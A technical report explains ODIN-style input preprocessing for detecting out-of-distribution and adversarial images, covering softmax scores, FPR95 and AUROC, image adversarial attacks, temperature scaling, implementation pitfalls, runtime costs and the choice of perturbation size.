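# Input Preprocessing for Detecting Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Inputs

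## What the detector has to decide

An image classifier, usually a neural network, gives every picture one label from a fixed list, whatever the picture shows. A network trained only on cats, dogs and horses will label a photograph of a truck as one of the three, often with high confidence. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. OOD detection is the task of noticing OOD inputs, such as the truck, and declining to label them. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the problem to the closed-set assumption behind most machine learning, that test data will come from the same source as training data. They add that nobody can model every other distribution that test data might come from.

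Adversarial examples, which are ordinary images altered slightly and deliberately so that the model misclassifies them, cause a similar failure. A detector can handle both problems by computing a score for each input, higher for inputs more likely to be in-distribution, and rejecting any input that scores below a threshold, τ. With input preprocessing, the detector first changes the image by a small amount chosen to raise the score, then computes the score of the changed image.

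In the *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat an image as OOD when its true label is missing from the classifier's list. They point out that a blurry dog is still a dog, so a good detector should accept the image even though it looks odd.

### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit, which can be of any size and sign. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ into probabilities:

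$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_N}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the logits for an image are 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The classifier predicts "cat". The softmax score is the largest probability, 84.4%.

If the network is then given a picture of a truck, which shows few features of any of the three animals, it might produce logits of −6, −8 and −9. The probabilities are the same as before, with 84.4% for cat, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, and there is no fourth class for the truck. The 84.4% therefore reflects only how far the logit for "cat" exceeds those for "dog" and "horse", and gives no information about whether the image resembles anything in the training set.

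The exponential makes matters worse. Doubling the first set of logits, to 8, 4 and 2, raises the softmax score from 84.4% to 98.0%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that something similar happens far from the training data, because neural networks behave largely like linear functions, whose outputs become more extreme further out. In the paper's experiment, a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was given 10,000 images of random noise. It gave some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases, and its average confidence in those cases was 92.8%. A radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and so doesn't behave linearly, made no such mistakes, but the paper also reports that such networks generalise poorly.

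### The simplest detector, and how to grade it

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found the same overconfidence (noise scored 91% on average on their MNIST classifier) but still proposed using the softmax score. Their detector accepts an input when its softmax score reaches τ and rejects it otherwise. It needs no retraining and no extra network. It works if familiar images tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones, even if both score high and the scores are not accurate as probabilities. Later detectors are designed to improve on this baseline.

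Measuring a ranking takes some care. Suppose a detector has scored ten images, five of each kind:

| Kind of image | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.71 |
| OOD | 0.95, 0.80, 0.66, 0.52, 0.41 |

FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the in-distribution ones. With only five in-distribution images, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so τ has to be 0.71. Two OOD images, scoring 0.95 and 0.80, also pass, so FPR95 is 40%. A lower FPR95 is better. TNR95 is the share of OOD images rejected at the same threshold, which is 60% here.

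AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random OOD one. In the toy set, the in-distribution image scores higher in 21 of the 25 such pairs, so AUROC is 84%. Random guessing gives 50%.

The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested the softmax baseline in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the preprocessing detector ODIN. They used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it against cropped pictures from Tiny ImageNet. The AUROC was 95.3%, which seems nearly perfect, but the FPR95 was 34.7%, meaning that the detector accepted just over a third of the Tiny ImageNet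 images.

FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers treat the same class as positive. "Positive" above means in-distribution, as it does for Liang and colleagues and in the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025). Zhang and colleagues, whose OpenOOD benchmark is widely used, count OOD images as positive. Their FPR95 sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the OOD images, then measures the share of in-distribution images it wrongly rejects. On the toy set, catching all five OOD images requires a threshold above 0.95, which also rejects the in-distribution images at 0.93, 0.88 and 0.71. The same ten scores now give an FPR95 of 60% instead of 40%. AUROC stays at 84% because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the scores leaves the order within every pair unchanged.

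### Near and far

The baseline's performance depends heavily on what it has to reject. Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 95% separating CIFAR-10 from photographs of scenes, and 85% separating handwritten digits from typeface letters. For the random noise that received 91% average confidence, the AUROC was still 90% because real digits scored even higher. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles, the AUROC for separating weblog text from newspaper text was only 61% because the weblogs were too similar to the training data.

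Researchers now split test data accordingly. Near-OOD data resembles the training data closely and far-OOD data differs from it plainly. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count as near two other collections of object photographs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with overlapping images removed. Their far group holds handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The softmax baseline's AUROC in their tests, in per cent:

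| Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 85.2 |

In the CIFAR-100 row, the "far" images were slightly harder for the baseline than the "near" ones, the reverse of what the labels suggest. An image that looks plainly different to a person may not get a different softmax score. In the ImageNet row, near-OOD is harder, but more or less by construction. ImageNet-1K has a thousand varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues judged that meaning alone could not settle what counts as near, so they sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps this grouping, but not every paper does. OpenOOD puts iNaturalist, a set of wildlife and plant photographs, under far, while *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection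 with CLIP-Like Models* lists it under near.

A number could replace such judgements. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) measures how far apart two data sets are with the confusion log probability, which is the logarithm of the average probability that a group of classifiers gives to out-of-distribution images belonging to a known class. A lower value means the data sets are further apart.

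FPR95 also depends on which class counts as positive. *RankOOD* (2025) lists an FPR95 of 48.17% for the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10's near-OOD group. The AUROC beside it matches OpenOOD's to the second decimal, so the paper probably uses OpenOOD's convention, in which FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly rejected. In that case, the 48.17% shouldn't be compared with the 34.7% reported by Liang and colleagues.

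### Inputs that someone has optimised

An OOD image is unfamiliar by accident, but an adversarial example comes from a deliberate search for inputs that fool a particular model. That search finds errors that chance almost never would. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with random noise added, even when the noise is much larger. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) could make a standard ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change invisible to humans.

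An attack budget, ρ, limits how much the attacker can change the input. It usually limits the largest change to any single pixel value (the $L_\infty$ distance), but some attacks use the Euclidean distance ($L_2$) or the number of altered pixels ($L_0$) instead. Attack papers usually write ε for the budget, but this report uses ρ because ε is also the usual symbol for the size of the detector's step. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

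The attacker's search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, which gives how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label, so a high loss means low confidence in the right answer. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient in training, can also hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its input gradient has 3,072 numbers, one for each value an attacker could change.

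The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, uses only the signs in that list. It moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \rho \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $L$ the loss. A step this small works because its effects add up across pixels. Suppose the gap of 2 between the cat and dog logits in the earlier example is a linear function of the 3,072 pixel values, with weights of size 0.1. Moving each value by 0.01 against the sign of its weight shrinks the gap by 0.01 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 3.1, which flips the predicted label to dog. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the gap by about 0.06.

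FGSM made one of Goodfellow's networks misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers, using a perturbation budget of 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. A detector that accepts any input with a high softmax score would accept most of those misclassified images.

Later attacks spend more computation on the search:

- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats FGSM in small steps, one brightness level out of 255 at a time in their experiments, and after each step clips the image back to within the budget.
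- Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, usually started from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better.
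- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, approximate the classifier by a linear one, step to its nearest decision boundary, and repeat until the label changes. The result sits barely across the boundary, where the top two classes are almost tied, so its softmax score can't be much above 50%.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that disappears once the target class's logit leads all others by a chosen margin, κ. With three classes, a lead of 5 already guarantees a softmax score of 98.7%, so the attacker can more or less order the confidence he wants.

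The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the algorithm. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has no such access but can build adversarial examples on a substitute model, and these often transfer to the target. When a detector guards the classifier, it also matters whether the attacker knows about the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows the detection scheme but not its trained parameters, and one who knows everything. An attack can therefore be white-box with respect to the classifier but designed without knowledge of the detector, and such an attack is easy to mistake for a severe test.

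*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that in no way suggests the defence will withstand further attacks.

Input preprocessing applies the FGSM step in the opposite direction. The detector usually doesn't know the true label, so it takes the label the model has just predicted and moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that makes that label more probable. The softmax score then tends to rise for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Goodfellow and colleagues in effect tried this on random noise in 2014. After a single gradient step towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class, the model confidently assigned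 the noise to that class 75.3% of the time, averaged over the ten classes. A rise in the score is therefore not enough to identify an in-distribution image, and the method of Liang and colleagues relies on the rise being larger for in-distribution images than for others.

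## Computing the step that raises confidence

ODIN (Out-of-Distribution Detector for Neural Networks), the method of Liang and colleagues, works on a trained classifier without changing its weights. It extends the softmax baseline by dividing the logits by a large number before converting them to probabilities and by applying input preprocessing. The two changes help for different reasons, and the division accounts for most of the improvement in the published results.

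### The procedure

The large number is the temperature, $T$. If the classifier has $N$ classes and produces logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_N(x)$ for an image $x$, the probability of class $i$ at temperature $T$ is

$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax function. A higher temperature pulls all the probabilities towards $1/N$ without changing their order, so the predicted class stays the same.

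Once $T$, ε and τ have values, the procedure for each image is:

1. Run the network on the original image $x$ (a forward pass) and note the predicted class, $\hat{y}$.
2. Take the logarithm of that class's probability, $\log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)$, and run backpropagation (a backward pass) to get its gradient with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which gives a changed image $\tilde{x}$.
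4. Run the network on $\tilde{x}$ (a second forward pass) and take the largest probability at temperature $T$.
5. Accept the image if that probability exceeds τ, and reject it otherwise.

The formula for the changed image is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\big)$$

The detector uses the changed image only to compute a score. If it accepts the input, the label still comes from the original image, so the step cannot make a correct label wrong.

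Liang and colleagues mostly chose $T = 1000$ and ε = 0.0014 for a DenseNet (a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones) trained on CIFAR-10. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1. On that scale, one brightness level in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the step moves each value by a little over a third of a level, far too little to see.

### Why a high temperature helps

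Write $\Delta_i = z_{\hat{y}} - z_i$ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of class $i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{z_{\hat{y}}/T}$ gives

$$S_{\hat{y}}(x;T) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i} e^{-\Delta_i/T}}$$

When $T$ is much larger than the gaps, every exponent is close to zero, and $e^{-u}$ is approximately $1 - u + u^2/2$. Substituting that into the sum gives

$$S_{\hat{y}}(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{N-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

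Here $U_1$ is the average gap between the top logit and the others, and $U_2$ is the average squared gap:

$$U_1 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \Delta_i, \qquad U_2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \Delta_i^2$$

The score rises with $U_1$ and falls with $U_2$. Liang and colleagues measured both on their DenseNet. The CIFAR-10 images tended to have a larger $U_1$ than the OOD images, which helps detection. But among images with the same $U_1$, the CIFAR-10 images also had a larger $U_2$, which lowers their scores.

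Since $U_2$ equals $U_1^2$ plus the variance of the gaps, a larger $U_2$ at the same $U_1$ means the gaps are more uneven. Liang and colleagues suggest that this happens because some of the classes in CIFAR-10 look alike and others don't. A photograph of a dog, for example, produces a logit for "cat" close to the one for "dog", and much lower logits for "car" and "truck". For an image cropped from Tiny ImageNet, their network produced one large logit and nine others close together.

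An illustrative calculation with ten classes shows the effect. Suppose that for a dog photograph the top logit leads "cat" by 2 and the other eight classes by 12. For an unfamiliar image, the top logit leads all nine others by 5. The softmax scores are:

| Temperature | Dog photograph | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| 10 | 23.7% | 15.5% |
| 1000 | 10.098% | 10.045% |

At $T = 1$, the unfamiliar image scores higher. The exponentials for distant classes are so small that the score depends almost entirely on the closest competing class, and the dog photograph has a close one. At $T = 10$ and above, the eight distant classes also affect the score, and the dog photograph scores higher.

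In the limit, only $U_1$ matters. The exact relation is

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} T\left(N - \frac{1}{S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)}\right) = (N-1)\,U_1(x)$$

The order of the scores then no longer depends on $T$, so raising the temperature further doesn't improve detection. Liang and colleagues prove that the detection error approaches a constant as $T$ grows, and in their experiments the benefit had mostly levelled off by $T = 100$. A detector could equally well skip the exponentials and rank images by $U_1$ directly. This is close to what Salehi and colleagues mean when they write that a large temperature takes the softmax score back to "logit space".

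A high temperature makes the score meaningless as a probability. With ten classes and $T = 1000$, every image scores close to 10%. Salehi and colleagues contrast this with calibration, which uses a much milder temperature so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. ODIN's score only ranks images, and τ must be set among values that differ in the third or fourth decimal place.

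Temperature also can't separate images whose logit gaps are identical. The cat photograph and the truck in the earlier three-class example both had gaps of 2 and 3, so they get the same score at every temperature. Telling them apart requires information beyond the logit gaps, and the gradient can supply some.

### Why the step helps

Write $g$ for the gradient of $\log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)$ with respect to the pixel values. The step changes pixel value $j$ by ε times the sign of $g_j$. To a first approximation, that raises the log probability by ε times $|g_j|$, because a number multiplied by its own sign is its absolute value. Adding up the contributions of all pixel values gives

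$$\log S_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x};T) \approx \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T) + \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert g \rVert_1$, the 1-norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. No other change of at most ε per pixel value gives a larger first-order rise. Since every image gets a step of the same size, how much its log score rises depends only on its gradient norm. The approximation fails when ε is too large, which is one reason why its size needs a careful search.

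At high temperature the gradient takes a simpler form. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

$$g = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\nabla_x z_{\hat{y}} - \sum_i S_i \nabla_x z_i\Big)$$

With $T = 1000$ all the probabilities $S_i$ are close to $1/N$, so the bracket is almost exactly the gradient of $m(x)$, the top logit minus the average of all $N$ logits. This logit margin is the same quantity as $U_1$ up to a factor of $(N-1)/N$. ODIN at high temperature therefore ranks images, approximately, by

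$$m(x) + \varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x m(x) \rVert_1$$

Temperature scaling supplies the margin and the step adds a second measurement, of how steeply the margin rises as the pixels change.

The formula for $g$ also explains why the step combines well with a high temperature. At $T = 1$, an image with a score of 99.9% has a very small gradient, because the classes other than the predicted one share only 0.1% of the probability. Its score also can't rise by more than 0.1 percentage points. Many in-distribution images score this high at $T = 1$, but at $T = 1000$ no image has a score close to 100%.

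Suppose a classifier has ten classes, with $T = 1000$ and ε = 0.0014, and two images, one in-distribution and one OOD, both have a mean logit gap $U_1$ of 10. If we ignore the small $U_2$ term, both score 1/(10 − 0.09), or 0.10091, so temperature scaling alone cannot separate them. Suppose also that the 1-norm of the logit-margin gradient is 2,000 for the in-distribution image and 800 for the OOD image.

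| | In-distribution | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the step | 0.10091 | 0.10091 |
| 1-norm of the margin's gradient | 2,000 | 800 |
| Rise in the margin (ε × norm) | 2.8 | 1.12 |
| Rise in the log score (margin's rise ÷ T) | 0.0028 | 0.00112 |
| Score after the step | 0.10119 | 0.10102 |

A threshold of 0.1011 now accepts the first image and rejects the second. The difference is larger than it looks, because it amounts to 1.68 on the scale of the logits, compared with an average gap of 10.

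### How well established is the difference in gradients?

Liang and colleagues found that, on their DenseNet, CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradient norms than images from most of the OOD sets. This result is empirical and doesn't follow from the derivation. The step is useful only if it adds information beyond the softmax score, so the more relevant comparison is between images with the same score. Among these, the CIFAR-10 images again had the larger norm on average, at both $T = 1000$ and $T = 1$. They connect this to earlier work on adversarial examples, which showed that small changes to in-distribution images can alter softmax scores a great deal, but they give no proof.

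Jevnisek and Avidan (2022), in *Learning ODIN*, repeated the comparison on five OOD sets, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, and found the same pattern in both the gradient norms and the logit gaps. They then tried to strengthen the pattern by adding a term to the training loss that compares the softmax gradient for the correct class with the gradients for the other classes. After this training, the norms for CIFAR-10 images spread to higher values, while the norms for four of the five OOD sets barely changed.

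If the step works because of the difference in norms, ODIN should have improved with the new loss, and on CIFAR-10 it did. Averaged over ten OOD sets, its FPR95 fell from 27.8% to 25.1% on one network, from 35.3% to 27.6% on another and from 36.6% to 30.2% on a third. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, FPR95 fell by two or three points on two of the networks and rose from 55.8% to 60.1% on the third. The support from CIFAR-10 is weakened because the new loss also widened the logit gaps for CIFAR-10 images, so some of the improvement may have come through the temperature part of ODIN.

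Other gradients can show the opposite pattern. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) plots gradients on a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and finds them larger and more scattered for photographs of house numbers than for CIFAR-10 images. It differentiates the predicted class's logit with respect to the network's late internal features, whereas ODIN differentiates with respect to the pixels, so the two findings can both be true. The pattern of larger gradients for in-distribution images describes one particular gradient on the networks and data that people have tested, not a general law, and ODIN users would do well to check it on their own.

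### What the 2017 experiments found

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN mainly on two kinds of network, a 100-layer DenseNet and a 28-layer Wide ResNet with ten times the usual number of channels per layer. Each was trained separately to classify CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The OOD images included 10,000 from Tiny ImageNet, either cropped or shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels; scenes from LSUN prepared in the same two ways; 8,925 shrunken scenes from iSUN; and two kinds of random noise.

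For each OOD set, they used 1,000 images to choose $T$ and ε and tested on the rest. They therefore tuned the detector on images from the same set it had to reject, and a deployed system usually wouldn't have such images.

The paper's headline result is for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data. FPR95 fell from 34.7% with the plain softmax score to 4.3% with ODIN, and AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. The improvement was much smaller on the Wide ResNet, where FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4% and AUROC rose from 92.9% to 94.2%. The Wide ResNet was the better classifier, with a test error of 3.71% against the DenseNet's 4.81%, so higher accuracy on familiar images did not mean that ODIN worked better.

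CIFAR-100 was harder. With the DenseNet, FPR95 fell from 67.8% to 17.3% on cropped Tiny ImageNet, but only from 82.2% to 44.3% on the shrunken version. With the Wide ResNet, it fell from 79.2% to 55.9% on the shrunken images. Both are large gains over the baseline, but the detectors still accepted about half of the shrunken images they should have rejected. When the unfamiliar images were held-out classes of CIFAR-100 itself, ODIN barely improved on the baseline.

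How much of the gain came from the step? The headline figures mix the two changes, but the paper's appendix allows a separation. Liang and colleagues also tested settings chosen on one OOD set against all the others. For cropped LSUN scenes, the best setting on both networks was $T = 1000$ with ε = 0, which is temperature scaling with no step. The results for that setting can stand next to those for the setting chosen on cropped Tiny ImageNet, which includes a step of 0.0014 on the DenseNet and 0.0005 on the Wide ResNet. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

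| Network | OOD images | Softmax score | Temperature only | Temperature and step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet, shrunken | 40.7 | 14.9 | 7.5 |
| DenseNet | LSUN, shrunken | 33.6 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| DenseNet | iSUN | 37.2 | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| Wide ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.9 | 27.1 | 23.4 |
| Wide ResNet | Tiny ImageNet, shrunken | 45.6 | 32.9 | 25.5 |
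| Wide ResNet | LSUN, shrunken | 35.0 | 25.6 | 18.9 |
| Wide ResNet | iSUN | 40.6 | 28.9 | 21.8 |

In the headline test, temperature scaling accounts for 28.1 of the 30.4 percentage points of improvement. Its share ranges from 58% to 92% across the eight rows. Salehi and colleagues also conclude that temperature usually helps more than the step does.

The step looks better when judged by the share of remaining errors it removes. On the DenseNet, it roughly halved them for the shrunken images and for iSUN, for instance from 14.9% to 7.5%. The order in which the changes are compared also matters, because Liang and colleagues found that the step helps at $T = 1$ as well, and whichever change comes first is likely to get credit for the easier cases. Still, input preprocessing accounts for far less than the full drop from 34.7% to 4.3%. On the cropped LSUN scenes, which the table omits, the step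 made detection worse.

### Mistakes in the code

ODIN takes about a dozen lines of code. Most mistakes in that code produce plausible scores instead of a crash, but most are easy to spot for someone who knows what to look for.

The sign is easy to get wrong. Liang and colleagues wrote their formula with two minus signs, as $x - \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(-\nabla_x \log S)$, because software normally computes the gradient of the loss, $-\log S$, and then subtracts it. Dropping one of the minus signs makes the step lower the score instead of raising it. Jevnisek and Avidan print the formula with only one, as $x - \varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x S)$, though this may be only a misprint.

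With the wrong sign, the scores of the two images in the worked example would fall to about 0.1006 and 0.1008, and the in-distribution image would now have the lower score. A sign error shows up as nearly every score dropping after a small step instead of rising.

The next mistake is to apply ε in the wrong units. Most classifiers take normalised pixel values, which the software computes from values between 0 and 1 by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by the channel's standard deviation. Liang's *ODIN* code uses standard deviations of about 0.25 for CIFAR images and divides the sign of the gradient by them before taking the step, so ε = 0.0014 moves each original pixel value by 0.0014.

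Without this division, the actual step is about 0.00035, a quarter of the intended size. The scores then stay close to those from temperature scaling alone, and a search for the best ε gives a value about four times the published one.

This matters when people copy a published ε into a new system. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (Lee and Kang, 2026) uses ODIN with the published values of $T = 1000$ and ε = 0.0014 and applies the step to normalised pixels. Unless Lee and Kang also rescaled the step, it was considerably smaller than in the 2017 experiments.

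Using a library doesn't remove the problem. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin* rescales only if the user supplies the standard deviations, and its default ε is 0.05, more than twelve times the largest value that Liang and colleagues tried. Another Python library, detectors, doesn't rescale at all, and its default ε is 0, so its ODIN method applies only temperature scaling unless the user sets ε.

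Results that a paper lists for ODIN may not involve input preprocessing. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, found that the step brought no further improvement on ImageNet, so they set ε to 0, which turns preprocessing off in their ODIN results there.

A third mistake is running the detector with gradients switched off, which is how deployed classifiers usually run to save memory. In the best case, the backward pass stops with an error. The pytorch-ood function checks for PyTorch's inference mode, prints a warning and turns the mode off during the step.

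It is worse if the program catches the error and continues with the unchanged image. The scores are then exactly those of temperature scaling alone, whatever the value of ε, so a quick test is to change ε and see whether the scores change. If the gradient is all zeros, Liang's code would make every pixel slightly darker, because it treats zero as positive.

An implementation can also cancel the effect of the temperature, as pytorch-ood does with its default settings. The library's function passes the logits divided by $T$ to a loss function that expects log probabilities, so the loss is the negative of the top logit divided by $T$. Since the step uses only the sign of the gradient, $T$ has no effect on the step, and the library then computes the final score at $T = 1$. A user can detect this by changing $T$ and seeing the same scores, or by noticing that a ten-class classifier produces scores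 near 1 when they should all be near 0.1.

The detectors library does use $T$ in the final score, but it computes the loss the same way. Its step raises the top logit regardless of how the other logits change, so the score may fall for images on which the others rise faster.

Rounding can also erase the step. A change of 0.0014 is only about a third of a brightness level, so saving the changed image as an ordinary 8-bit file returns every pixel to its original value. Rounding can affect the final scores too. Near 0.1, neighbouring numbers in the common 16-bit floating-point format are about 0.00006 apart, while the two scores in the worked example differ by only 0.00017. Calculating the softmax in 32 bits avoids this problem.

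### What one step costs

ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass per image, while an ordinary classifier needs only one forward pass. A backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass if it computes only the gradient for the pixels, and about twice as much if it also computes gradients for the weights, though ODIN doesn't use the weight gradients. ODIN should therefore take three to four times as much compute as plain classification.

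Measurements on graphics processors roughly agree. Gu and colleagues timed a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, one image at a time, and found that ODIN took 3.05 times as long as the softmax baseline, with 3.2 times the arithmetic and twice the memory. The extra memory holds intermediate results that the backward pass needs but ordinary classification can discard. *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions* (2022) reports average times, over 10,000 images, of 3.1 milliseconds for ODIN and 0.7 for the softmax score, a ratio of 4.4.

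Input preprocessing can cause a larger slowdown on a CPU than on a GPU. According to *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), methods that use it ran about ten times slower than the baseline on a desktop Intel CPU and about four times slower on a GPU.

Whether this is worth paying depends on the alternatives. The energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, needs only one forward pass and took 1.05 times as long as the baseline in Gu and colleagues' measurements. They also compared FPR95 on a DenseNet, averaged over six OOD sets:

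| Training data | Softmax score | Energy score | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.7% | 26.6% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.1% | 68.5% | 58.1% |

On CIFAR-10, ODIN gains two percentage points over the energy score but takes about three times as long to run, and its AUROC is slightly lower, at 93.7% against 94.6%. On CIFAR-100, the gain is much larger, at ten points. Gu and colleagues' own method beats both, with 7.9% and 23.2%, and takes about twice as long as the baseline.

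ODIN has two further drawbacks that aren't reflected in the timings. It needs the network's weights to compute the gradient, so it can't run on a model that somebody else hosts and that returns only labels or probabilities. It also can't reuse stored features, because changing an image changes its features, so the changed image must go through the whole network again. Lee and Kang compared eleven detection scores on the same images, and they could compute all but ODIN from features stored after processing each image once.

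## Choosing the size of the perturbation

A badly chosen ε can make ODIN worse than the plain softmax score. A good value is easy to find with a sample of the OOD images the detector will face, but most users have no such sample. Researchers have tried several substitutes, which lower the detection rate by anywhere from almost nothing to fifty percentage points compared with using such a sample.

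### What happens as ε grows

A very small step raises every score by too little to change the ranking of many images. As ε grows, images with larger gradients, which are mostly in-distribution, rise above the others in the ranking. Beyond some point, detection gets worse. Liang and colleagues saw this decline on their networks and attributed it to the second-order and higher terms of the Taylor expansion, which the first-order formula for the step ignores.

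Adding the second-order term shows how the decline comes about. At high temperature ODIN ranks images approximately by the logit margin $m$, and after the step the margin is roughly

$$m(\tilde{x}) \approx m(x) + \varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x m(x) \rVert_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} c\,\varepsilon^2$$

Here $c = -s^\top H s$ measures how quickly the slope flattens in the direction of the step, where $s$ is the vector of gradient signs and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$. If $c$ is positive, the rise slows and eventually reverses.

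The earlier worked example had an in-distribution image with a gradient norm of 2,000 and an OOD image with a norm of 800, both starting from the same margin. Suppose that $c$ is 400,000 for the first and 100,000 for the second. The margins then rise as follows:

| ε | In-distribution | OOD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 0.002 | 3.20 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| 0.004 | 4.80 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
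| 0.005 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.008 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 3.00 | −3.00 |

The difference between the two images' scores is largest at a perturbation size of 0.004, although the in-distribution image's score keeps rising until 0.005. At 0.008 the perturbation no longer helps, and at 0.01 the OOD image scores well above the in-distribution image.

### Searching with OOD images

Liang and colleagues tried 21 evenly spaced values of ε from 0 to 0.004, together with ten temperatures from 1 to 1000, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on their 1,000 tuning images. A few of their published values, such as 0.0005 and 0.0011, fall between grid points, so they must have searched more finely in places. When they varied the number of tuning images from 200 to 2,000, FPR95 stabilized above about 1,000 images.

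The chosen values vary widely. The table gives the range over five sets of OOD photographs. CIFAR-80 here means a random 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0–0.0014 | 0.0020–0.0036 | 0.0018–0.0038 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 0–0.0011 | 0.0002–0.0004 | 0.0024–0.0038 |
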